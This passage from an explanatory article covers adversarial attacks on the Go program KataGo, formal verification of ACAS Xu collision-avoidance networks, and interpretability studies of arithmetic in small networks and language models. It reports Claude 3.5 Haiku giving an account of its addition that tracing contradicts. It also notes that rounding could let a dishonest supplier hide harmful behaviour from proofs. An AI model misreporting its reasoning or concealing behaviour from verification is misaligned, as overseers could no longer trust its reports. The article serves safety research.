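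Architecture may still affect how serious the weakness is. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers, using 24 games with ring patterns from Wang and colleagues. The attack's estimated chance of success fell from 70% to 24%. But KataGo had also learned to beat the original opponent, and it then lost to retrained ones. Success against a fixed set of attacks is therefore weak evidence that a program is safe.

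With convolution ruled out as the sole cause, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A program that only plays an opponent of the same strength that judges positions the same way may never lose because of a mistake they share. If neither side recognises that a ring is in danger, neither will attack it, and the games will contain no examples to learn from. This explanation is plausible, but they reached it by elimination and did not train a comparable program without self-play. In the nine-round defence, almost a fifth of KataGo's games were against a different opponent, and that was not enough to remove the weakness. If self-play is the cause, fixing it would probably require much more varied opponents.

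### A blind spot about a rule

Tseng and colleagues also found a failure that didn't involve a ring. One opponent set up positions in which KataGo gave away two stones for nothing. KataGo could normally have captured one stone back, but here the superko rule forbade it because it would have repeated an earlier position. This opponent won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but did much worse when KataGo searched more.

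Wu found that the network's predictions in these positions stayed the same when the superko rule changed. The rule is one of the network's inputs, so this directly shows that the network's judgement did not depend on the rule, even where the rule decides the game. Wu attributes this to the same shape occurring often in ordinary games, where it is harmless because superko almost never matters. As with the rings, the network seems to have learned something that is nearly always right.

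A modest search can find the mistake with the two stones, because it becomes obvious two or three moves later. But a ring may be many moves from capture, and a search that stops before the capture relies on the same network that misjudges the ring.

### KataGo in 2026

In the Go Magic interview, Wu says that because of the added positions, KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. Wu still considers the underlying problem unsolved and says that people are "not entirely sure" why networks make this mistake.

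The interview also suggests a second kind of error. A group with two eyes is safe, because the opponent can't fill both at once. Players usually judge an eye to be false if the opponent controls two or more of the four points diagonal to it. This rule of thumb can fail for a ring, which may survive with two eyes that both look false. That error would make a program judge a safe ring to be dead, but in the attack KataGo evaluates a doomed ring as safe, so the error is unlikely to explain the attack by itself. It does suggest that more than one of the network's rules may fail on rings.

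In July 2026, KataGo's training website announced the first official release with transformer networks, a new architecture for the program, and described them as stronger and more efficient than all earlier models. The main training run began switching to them in late August. The experiment by Tseng and colleagues gives little reason to expect that this change alone will remove the weakness. Testing this would require training a new opponent against the new networks, and even if that opponent failed, the result would not prove that the networks handle every position correctly.

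The best human players remain far behind KataGo in ordinary play. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 after months of preparation and with a two-stone advantage in each game. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin still wasn't confident of beating it consistently with that advantage. Pelrine's earlier wins were against an older version of KataGo, but the program had a nine-stone advantage.

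### Learning from a program without explaining it

Pelrine learned how to beat KataGo without knowing why the network misjudges rings. Chess players have similarly learned from a program's strengths. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. Schut and colleagues searched its internal activity for patterns that corresponded to strategic ideas, and selected ideas that were unusual in human games and that another network could learn from examples. Four grandmasters studied AlphaZero's moves in positions illustrating these ideas, and then did better on puzzles of the same kind.

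The study had only four players, and practice may account for some of their improvement. Still, it is evidence that people can learn useful things from a network without a full explanation of how it chooses its moves. Go professionals have learned from AI in a similar way on a larger scale. The commentator Park Jung-sang told The Korea Times that without ten years of learning from AI, human players would have struggled against KataGo even with a three-stone advantage.

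This kind of learning gives people better moves but is a poor way to find where the program goes wrong. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo to analyse games since 2019, yet Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the ring weakness before they trained an opponent to look for flaws.

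## Aircraft collision-avoidance networks checked by formal proof

A trained opponent can show that a Go program has a weakness, but if it finds none, the program may still have one. For much smaller networks, a program called a solver can settle whether a weakness exists by *formal verification*, a mathematical proof that a system has a stated property for every input in a stated range. If the property is false, the solver returns an input that violates it. Researchers developed much of this technique on 45 small networks that advise unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. The proofs do not require understanding how the networks produce their advice.

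### A table compressed into 45 networks

The networks belong to an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Once a second, the system takes in seven quantities: the distance, direction and heading of the other aircraft (the intruder), the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose their vertical separation, and the previous advice. It gives one of five pieces of advice. "Clear of conflict" means no turn is needed. The other four are a weak turn (1.5 degrees a second) or a strong turn (3 degrees a second), to the left or right.

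Engineers first computed the collision-avoidance advice by numerical optimisation and stored it as a table of scores. Even a thinned-out version had 120 million grid points with five scores each and took up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for certified aircraft computers. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) trained a 2.4-megabyte neural network to reproduce the scores. It ran 50 times slower than the table, so they replaced it with 45 smaller networks, one for each combination of nine vertical-separation times and five previous pieces of advice. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs and outputs the five scores.

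Engineers can validate a network unusually thoroughly by comparing it with the table at every grid point. The single large network gave different advice from the table at 2.02% of these points. In flight, however, the measurements usually fall between grid points. The table then uses the nearest entry, whereas a network computes a new value that nobody has checked. Sharp jumps in the table are especially hard for these networks to reproduce, because they compute continuous functions. One penalty in the table made the score for "clear of conflict" drop abruptly, in places from about 0 to −15 or lower. The networks smoothed out this drop and also made errors well away from it. Julian and colleagues removed the penalty from the training data and added it back afterwards by formula.

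A network's smooth curve can also be better than the table's nearest entry. In 10 million simulated encounters, the final networks had a near-collision rate of 1.45 in 10,000, compared with 1.47 for the table. Requiring networks to match the table exactly would therefore be the wrong safety requirement. But Julian and colleagues point out that simulations can't guarantee correct behaviour in every state.

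### How the solver decides

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) tested a version of the networks with 300 units each. Each unit computes a weighted sum z of its inputs. If z is positive, the unit is on and outputs z. Otherwise it is off and outputs 0. Once every unit is fixed as on or off, the network is a linear formula, and a standard method called simplex can quickly determine whether any input in a given range violates the property. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations of on and off, which is too many to check one by one.

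A network with one input and two units shows how a solver avoids most of them:

a = max(0, x)
b = max(0, 2x − 1)
y = a − b

Suppose a table has entries at x = 0 and x = 1, both with a score of 0. The network's output, y, is 0 at both points, so it matches the table. To check whether y stays at or below 0.6 for every x from 0 to 1, the solver searches for an x in that range where y is above 0.6.

Unit a needs no splitting into cases, because x is never negative in this range and so a = x throughout. The sum inside unit b runs from −1 to 1, so the solver considers both cases:

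- If b is off, then x ≤ 0.5 and y = x, so y is at most 0.5.
- If b is on, then x ≥ 0.5 and y = x − (2x − 1) = 1 − x, so y is again at most 0.5.

Neither case allows a violation, which proves the property for all the infinitely many values of x.

If we lower the limit to 0.4, the solver can try x = 0.45, which gives a = 0.45. The sum inside b is −0.1, so b = 0 and y = 0.45. This is a counterexample, and it lies between two table entries where the network was exactly right. The solver finds it without splitting any cases.

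Reluplex works in a similar way on a larger scale. It lets a unit's output temporarily disagree with its input, then repairs these disagreements one at a time. It splits a unit into on and off cases only after repairing it five times. It also narrows the range of values each unit can take, which often fixes the unit as on or off. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of the units was often enough to settle the rest. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

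### Proofs, counterexamples and running times

Katz and colleagues tested ten properties. The hours are totals for all the networks on which the solver reached an answer.

| Property | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: score for "clear" stays within a fixed limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 false | 23 |
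| 3. Intruder just ahead and approaching: never "clear" | 42 | proved | 7.8 |
| 4. Intruder just ahead, moving away but slower: never "clear" | 42 | proved | 3.5 |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5.4 |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear" | 1 | proved | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timed out | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear" | 1 | false | 11 |
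| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | proved | 28 |
| 10. Intruder far away after "strong left": "clear" | 1 | proved | 5.5 |

The solver's counterexample to property 8 was a real error, because the network contradicted the table on that input. Simulations had already revealed the discrepancy, and the team planned to correct it by retraining the network.

Solvers have since become much faster. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that three tools answered all 186 questions in the ACAS Xu set, each with a limit of 116 seconds. The tools proved that the property held in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47.

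### True properties that give little protection

A proof covers only the range specified in the property, which can be much narrower than the property's description suggests. Property 3 covers only distances of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, with both aircraft flying at 960 feet per second or more, though it sounds like a basic guarantee that the system will react to an aircraft coming straight at it. At those speeds the aircraft would meet in less than a second. A strong turn would move the aircraft sideways by only about 20 feet in that time, so a first alert at that point would be useless. The property also allows any turn, including one in the wrong direction.

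Some properties, such as *local robustness*, need less knowledge of flying. Local robustness means that small changes to a chosen input do not alter the advice. For one input, Reluplex proved that changing the network's input values by up to 0.025 could not alter the advice, but found a change within 0.05 that did. Such a result is hard to interpret alone because the advice has to change somewhere. An engineer still has to decide how close to the chosen input a change in advice is acceptable.

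### Whole encounters

The networks give new advice every second, and each piece of advice changes the situation for the next. A series of decisions can therefore end in a collision even if every decision satisfies the ten properties. So Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the networks and the moving aircraft together (closed-loop analysis). They assumed easy conditions, with perfect sensors, an intruder flying straight at constant speed, and an aircraft that follows advice exactly and at once.

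Bak and Tran started from near collisions, where the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation. They worked out which states one second earlier could have led there, and ran the networks to check which of those states would have produced the advice needed to get there. They repeated this until no earlier state was possible or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, where encounters begin. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks. They then replayed each near collision without the rounding to check that it still happened.

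The search usually found a real collision in less than a minute. In one case, a slow aircraft received an instruction to turn as soon as a fast intruder came within range, but by then it was too late. Retraining the networks to cover a longer range might prevent this. In a more worrying case, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path, and the advice steered it back into that path.

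Bak and Tran proved that, under their assumptions, the rounded system avoids every near collision for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took about 32 minutes. The proof does not cover the original networks without rounding, and the original system had a collision at 964 feet per second.

Random simulation rarely found these failures. When the aircraft started at different heights, 1.5 million simulations produced an average of 0.07 near collisions, so about 93% of batches that size would have contained none. For aircraft at the same height, each batch produced about 17, but only with the system's own aircraft flying at 452 feet per second or less, whereas the backward search found one at 882 feet per second.

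A bad result for this prototype does not rule out safe neural networks for collision avoidance. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, proved that other networks, inspired by ACAS X, were safe over whole encounters. Their proofs assumed limits on how the aircraft could move, and relaxing those limits could make encounters unsafe. A closed-loop proof therefore applies to real flights only if its model accurately describes how aircraft and pilots behave.

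### Rounding and mistakes in the tools

Most proofs concern an ideal network that calculates with exact real numbers, but computers round. In a common number format, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ comes to 0 because the computer can't store 2⁵³ + 1 exactly. Subtracting before adding gives the correct answer, 1. The order of additions in a network can depend on the hardware, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on different machines. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) proved that a correct proof about the ideal network may not hold for the network that runs. They also showed that a dishonest supplier could exploit this to hide harmful behaviour.

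For a network trained without malicious intent, rounding is most likely to matter when a property holds by a tiny margin. Checking the actual program code would also cover rounding, but the tools that do this work poorly on large networks, according to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025). Bak and Tran largely avoid the problem by running the network on each rounded input instead of reasoning about its formulas.

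The solvers also make mistakes. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed, with checks that kept the error small but did not guarantee a correct answer. In the 2026 competition, the organisers counted one incorrect answer from the winning tool, and 94 and 58 from two others. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its makers had Claude Code, an AI programming tool, write it over two months. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A "proved" answer is harder to check, so the organisers want solvers to eventually supply proofs that can be checked separately.

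### The size of network that tools can handle

The competition had 25 sets of questions in 2025, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. In 2026 it had 30, and the largest network had 138 million weights, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. The winner of the main part of the competition answered 3,164 of 3,373 questions.

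These figures overstate what the tools can do, because difficulty depends on the question as well as the network's size. Many questions are only about whether tiny changes to one picture can change its label. On two image networks with 2.5 and 3.8 million weights, the winner answered 160 of 200 such questions. On a set that included deliberately hard cases, it answered 38 of 60. Transformers are harder still to verify. The set made to test them used two image transformers with only 68,000 and 76,000 weights, and its designers had reduced the number of layers to make verification feasible.

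Large language models have billions of weights, so proofs about their full behaviour are far beyond current methods, but people can verify a small network that works with one. One competition set includes questions about a filter that should recognise when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network with 128 hidden units classifies the list. A solver can prove that the small network gives the right answer for every list within certain limits, which the designers set using rephrasings of a known question. The proof does not cover the language model, which might turn a new rephrasing into a list outside those limits.

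### Whether proof makes explanation unnecessary

Katz and colleagues present verification as a substitute for understanding. They write that the structure of large networks "renders them incomprehensible to humans", so people need automatic tools to reason about them. A successful proof shows that no input in the stated range, however rare, causes the failure, so distribution shift within that range does no harm. The explanations of X-ray networks and KataGo give no comparable guarantee. If engineers could prove that a realistic model of ACAS Xu never allows a near collision, explaining what its 300 units do would add little to safety.

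A common argument is that someone must understand the system to choose the right properties to prove. This is only partly convincing for ACAS Xu, because the understanding needed is mostly about flying. None of the ten properties refers to a unit inside a network, and "no near collisions" is an obvious requirement. The argument is stronger for medical models. A solver could have checked whether a pneumonia model ever treats asthma as lowering the risk, but researchers thought of that question only after reading such a rule in a learned model. For an X-ray network, nobody can write "this patient has pneumonia" as a condition on pixels, so there is no complete property to prove.

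Understanding the network also helps when a proof fails. Property 2 was false for 35 networks, but the team judged this acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away. The counterexamples alone could not have justified that decision. (Knowing a network's mechanism can also shorten a proof, as work on very small networks shows.)

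Explaining a counterexample can suggest where else a network might fail. In one collision that Bak and Tran found, the advice switched from "weak left" to "strong right" a few seconds before impact, just as the intruder's direction passed from −180 to 180 degrees. Both values mean directly behind, but the network receives them as numbers at opposite ends of its input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the cause. If they are right, the network may also fail in other encounters where the intruder crosses behind the aircraft, and engineers could try encoding the angle without a jump.

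## How neural networks add numbers

Researchers are much closer to fully explaining small networks that add numbers than they are to explaining a collision-avoidance network, where nobody has worked out what the 300 units do. Their field, *mechanistic interpretability*, studies a trained network's weights and internal activity to work out how it computes its outputs. Addition suits this work because people already know the right answers and several ways of getting them. Researchers still disagree about some of the steps these networks use.

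### A delayed jump in accuracy

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer to add modulo 113. Numbers wrap around to 0 after 112, as on a clock, so 100 + 20 = 7. The network has one layer, with four attention heads (components that move information between parts of the input) and 512 hidden units. It takes two numbers from 0 to 112 and scores each of the 113 possible answers.

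The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. Accuracy on the training pairs quickly reached 100%, while accuracy on the test pairs stayed low. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, test accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Power and colleagues had reported this kind of delayed generalisation, called *grokking*, in 2022.

The training also used weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights, so only those that help reduce the loss stay large. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, the networks never made the jump. With enough training data, the delay disappeared.

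### Adding numbers as angles

The network turns each number n into a point on a circle, at the angle wn, where

w = 2πk/p

Here p is the modulus and k is a whole number that sets how far apart neighbouring numbers lie on the circle. The point has the coordinates cos(wn) and sin(wn). To add a and b, the network combines their coordinates by two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

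sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

It then compares the result with every possible answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

This equals 1 if c is the right answer and is smaller otherwise. The network does the same on several circles, each with its own k, and adds up the results:

score(c) = Σₖ αₖ cos(wₖ(a + b − c))

where αₖ is the weight of each circle. Suppose p = 7 and the inputs are 5 and 4, so the right answer is 2. With three circles of equal weight, the scores are as follows.

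| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

On the first circle alone, the right answer scores only 0.38 higher than the closest wrong answers. Adding the scores from all the circles increases this margin to 3.5, because a wrong answer that lies close to the right one on one circle lies further away on another. With 113 numbers, a single circle would give a margin of only about 0.0015. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed used five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

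### Evidence from the weights and from ablation

Any list of 113 numbers can be written as a sum of waves of different frequencies, and the weights of a network with no particular structure would contain a little of every frequency. Nanda and colleagues found only six frequencies of any strength in the weights that represent the input numbers, and the later parts of the network used only five of them. The weights that turn the hidden units' outputs into scores consist almost entirely of cosines and sines at those five frequencies. The score formula above, with one adjustable αₖ for each circle, accounts for 95% of the variation in more than 1.4 million scores.

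A good fit doesn't prove that the network relies on these waves, so the researchers also removed frequencies from the final scores. Removing any one of the five clearly raised the loss, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%, which suggests that the rest was mostly noise. When the researchers removed the five cosines and five sines from the hidden units' outputs, the loss rose from less than a millionth to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that comes from giving every answer an equal chance.

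As a further check, the researchers replaced the outputs of 433 of the 512 hidden units with simple formulas, each built from waves of a single frequency. Accuracy stayed the same and the loss rose by only 3%.

The explanation also helped the researchers work out what had happened during the long delay. They measured how well the network did throughout the training run with only the five key frequencies, and how well it did on the training pairs without them. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, it gradually came to rely on the angle method, even though its ordinary training and test losses barely moved. Test accuracy jumped only after that, when weight decay removed the memorised answers. The researchers could not predict when the jump would come.

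The value of this explanation is that it tests the method on a case where people can check the result. It isn't needed to find the network's errors, because a computer can test all 12,769 input pairs in moments.

### Pairs of numbers that a second algorithm handles badly

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls the angle method the Clock and describes a second method, the Pizza, in networks that add modulo 59. The paper compares an ordinary transformer with one whose attention is fixed to give both inputs equal weight. Both can add perfectly. According to the paper, ordinary attention lets a network multiply the coordinates, as the trigonometric identities require, but fixed attention can only average them.

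Averaging two points on a circle gives the midpoint of the line between them, which lies inside the circle, like a topping on a pizza. Its coordinates are

cos(w(a − b)/2) · ( cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2) )

The midpoint's direction therefore gives half the angle of the sum, except that it may point the opposite way. The hidden units can correct this because they can compute absolute values, and

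|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

Doubling the angle in this way makes both directions give the same result. The score for answer c is then approximately

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

This is the Clock's formula multiplied by a factor that depends on the difference between the inputs. The factor is zero when a and b are opposite each other on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, but their sums are 8 and 10, so a midpoint at the centre doesn't determine the answer.

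When p is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite. They come closest when

2k(a − b) ≡ ±1 (mod p)

and the factor is then sin(π/2p), or about 0.03 for p = 59. One of the networks in the study relied mainly on circles with k = 17, 3 and 44. Solving the equation for these circles gives weakest differences of 26, 10 and 2. The table shows the factor on each circle.

| Difference between a and b | k = 17 | k = 3 | k = 44 |
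|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| 26 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.34 |

Zhong and colleagues tested this by keeping only one circle at a time. The fixed-attention network's accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between the two input numbers, as the Pizza formula predicts. The ordinary transformer showed no such pattern. The Pizza formula also explained more than 99% of the variation in the fixed-attention network's scores on each circle, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

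Knowing how this network works is enough to predict which inputs will cause trouble before running any of them. But the failures appear only when researchers remove parts of the network. With one circle, it answered 32.8% of pairs correctly, and with three circles 91.4%, though a footnote in the paper gives 99.7% for the three main ones. The complete network makes no errors, because when one circle handles an input poorly, another handles it well.

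The complete network also has three extra circles, each paired with a main circle, on which the numbers turn twice as fast. Two numbers that are nearly opposite on the main circle are neighbours on the extra one. The extra circles contribute little to the final answers. Zhong and colleagues suspect that they formed early in training to make up for the weak pairs, and that the network later stopped relying on them.

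Neither method covers every network. In one set of experiments, only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, by a strict measure. Others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left these networks for later work.

### One method or two

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that both methods are versions of a single strategy. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 17 is the only number below 35 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5 and 3 when divided by 7.

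A prime modulus such as 59 has no factors besides 1 and itself, so the network has to use approximate groups. Each hidden unit is active for a set of numbers that lie close together on one circle. The right answer belongs to the active sets on every circle, while a wrong answer is usually missing from those on at least one. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For a modulus of 113, their formula implies that six circles chosen at random have at least a 90% chance of giving the right answer a lead of more than 0.6 over every wrong answer. Nanda and colleagues had found that their network used five circles for this modulus.

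In a follow-up, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined hundreds of trained networks, along with the original Clock and Pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. Both kinds of network formed the same disc of midpoints in the first hidden layer. The researchers conclude that the Clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

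This conflicts less with the earlier work than it seems to. Nanda and colleagues said only that attention and the hidden units *together* add the angles, and their formula for the final scores still holds. They also fitted the hidden units' outputs, whereas the newer papers fitted the inputs. Because a unit replaces negative values with zero, its output can contain products of waves even when its input is a plain sum of waves. But two networks that start with the same midpoints can still end up with different scores, so they may have different weak pairs.

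The same ideas extend to multiplication. Earlier researchers had found that networks trained to multiply modulo a prime used every frequency, with no clear pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) finds the pattern by treating each number as a power of one fixed number. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴. Adding the exponents gives 3⁶, which is 1, and 2 × 4 = 8 is also 1 modulo 7. A network can therefore multiply by adding exponents on circles. Its weights look disorderly when the numbers are listed in their usual order instead of by exponent.

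### Many explanations of one small network

A network might have more than one correct explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on a network small enough to examine exhaustively. It has two hidden layers of three units each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler steps:

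(A or B) and not (A and B)

(A and not B) or (B and not A)

The researchers looked for parts of the network that could compute XOR on their own, and found 85. They then listed the ways to read each part as logical steps that fitted its internal activity. They found an average of 536 readings per part, or about 45,500 in all.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from two possible algorithms and looking for places in the network where each might be carried out. To check a match, they changed an internal value in the network and compared the effect with that of the same change in the algorithm. They found perfect matches for both algorithms, in 159 places altogether. In further experiments, larger networks had more explanations, though training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number.

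Part of this abundance comes from lenient standards. A part of the network that can compute XOR alone is not necessarily the part that the whole network depends on. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise that the researchers added, so many different accounts fit them. Modular addition has thousands of inputs, and there the evidence clearly favoured the Pizza formula over the Clock formula for one network. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard, under which an explanation must also account for the parts it leaves out. They doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would be enough. (Other researchers have tried to score explanations numerically, starting with very small networks.)

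Méloux and colleagues also consider the view that several explanations of a network are acceptable if each helps people predict or control it. This view is reasonable for someone who wants to know where an unaltered network fails, as long as the explanations agree on every input that matters. It is riskier for someone who plans to modify the network, as the comparison of the two skull networks suggests.

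### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Language models learn arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text. Anthropic's 2025 paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traces how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The researchers replaced parts of the model with units that are easier to interpret, then followed how these units influenced each other on a single prompt.

The researchers found two main paths working in parallel. One estimates the rough size of the sum. The other computes the sum's last digit, 5, from the last digits of the two numbers, 6 and 9. If the estimate puts the sum between 88 and 97, for example, 95 is the only number in that range that ends in 5.

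When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens, but the tracing found no such procedure. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's summary for general readers, suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations written by people but had to learn to do arithmetic some other way. The summary also describes a calculation in which the model started from the final number and produced steps that led to it.

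The two accounts of the sum predict different mistakes. Someone who forgets to carry will answer 85 for 36 + 59 but will get 34 + 51 right, because it needs no carrying. A model that combines a rough estimate with a last digit could answer 75 or 95 for 34 + 51 if the estimate is far enough off. A tester who believed the model's own description would therefore look for errors mainly in sums that involve carrying, and could miss others.

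The tracing is also limited because it covers one prompt at a time and follows a substitute for the model that may leave out some of what the model does. When the researchers tested their account of a different behaviour in the same model, they often had to change the internal activity by much more than its normal range to get a clear effect. They took this as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism.

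### Many partial rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues gave four openly available language models (Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J) short problems such as "226 − 68 =", with numbers from 0 to 300. These models receive each such number as a single symbol, so they can't simply work through its digits one by one.

In Llama3-8B, about 200 hidden units in each of the later layers were enough to produce most of the correct answers. Nikankin and colleagues plotted when each of these units was active and found that 91% followed a recognisable rule. One unit, for instance, is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of answers in that range. Suppose the right answer is 158, and other units raise the scores of answers between 140 and 160 and of answers that end in 8. Only 158 satisfies all three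 rules. Each rule adds a little to the right answer's score, and the model does well when enough rules do this. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics".

The researchers tested this account by switching off all the units for one rule at a time. Accuracy on problems the rule applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and it fell less on other problems. Switching off units from several rules that applied to a problem did much more damage than switching off the same number from unrelated rules. The account therefore predicts fairly well which problems a damaged model will get wrong.

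The explanation is much less successful at predicting the undamaged model's mistakes. The researchers expected the model to fail on problems that too few rules covered. But when they compared 50 right answers with 50 wrong ones, they found that *more* rule units applied, on average, to the problems the model got wrong. The rules did add slightly less to the correct answer's score in those cases, but the difference was too small to reliably predict whether the model would get a particular problem wrong. The test also required knowing the correct answer in advance, so it could not be used on a problem nobody had solved.

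For numbers from 0 to 300, testing Llama3-8B directly is a better way to find its addition errors than explaining how it adds. The model gets about 97% of additions right, so it fails on roughly 2,700 of the 90,601 possible pairs, and a computer could test every pair and list the failures. An explanation would be more useful for larger numbers or sums inside long pieces of text, where there are too many cases to test, but Nikankin and colleagues did not show that their rules predict errors there.

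### Newer studies of language models

The partial rules may belong to a more general mechanism. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a study in which Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B, a slightly later model, uses the same base-10 addition mechanism for ordinary sums and for questions about months, weekdays and hours, such as which month comes six months after August. If so, a fault in that mechanism should cause errors in sums, dates and times alike, which we would not expect if the model used unrelated rules.

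The two descriptions are compatible because the shared mechanism also consists of parallel calculations, each of which leaves several answers possible until the model combines them. A rule about the last digit does the same job as a circle of ten numbers, and a rule about the size of the result narrows down the remaining answers. The small networks for modular addition combine partial information in much the same way.

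Researchers are also studying how widely these mechanisms apply. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) examines whether models use the same rule units when a problem appears in symbols, words or computer code. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still describes a unified account of how language models do arithmetic as an open problem. Claude 3.5 Haiku and the Llama 3 models date from 2024 and are far less capable than the leading models of late 2026, which may add numbers differently.

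## Measuring how much an explanation explains: very small networks

Researchers have no agreed way to tell when an account of a network is complete, even for small networks that only add numbers. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to make AI systems safe, has proposed a numerical test. In January 2026 it released a collection of tiny trained networks to try the test on, described in *AlgZoo*. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, or weights, and do simple jobs, such as finding the second-largest number in a list. The largest one that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. Despite a lot of work, ARC could not fully explain one with 432.

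### An explanation as an estimate

ARC treats an explanation of a network as an estimate of its loss or accuracy, derived from the weights without running the network on samples. It calls such an estimate *mechanistic*. ARC has no formal definition of the word, but its working rule is never to assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a hypothetical network for which a rough analysis suggests an average output of 0, but a hundred test inputs all give 1. Sampling would put the average at about 1. If there are 2ⁿ possible inputs, the mechanistic estimate is only 100/2ⁿ, which is practically 0 for large n, because it counts the hundred known cases but doesn't extrapolate from them until somebody finds the reason for the 1s. This is very strict, but it guards against a network that behaves well only on the kind of input people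 test.

A mechanistic estimate can still be poor. If a network chooses among ten positions, anyone can guess an accuracy of 10% without looking at the weights. The standard therefore needs a way to score estimates. This is easiest to see on a network that ARC has explained.

### A network with ten parameters

The smallest network that ARC works through receives two numbers, x and then y, and has to pick the position of the second-largest, which here is just the smaller one. Its two hidden units can do this perfectly with suitable weights. After the first number they hold

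u = max(0, x) and v = max(0, −x)

so u − v = x. After the second number they hold

u′ = max(0, y − u + v) = max(0, y − x)

v′ = max(0, u − v − y) = max(0, x − y)

The score for the first position is u′ − v′ = y − x, and the score for the second is x − y. For the numbers 3 and 5, the scores are 2 and −2, so the network picks the first position, which holds the 3.

ARC built this perfect version by hand after studying the trained one, whose weights are slightly off. In the trained network, the second score minus the first is

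c₀x − c₁y

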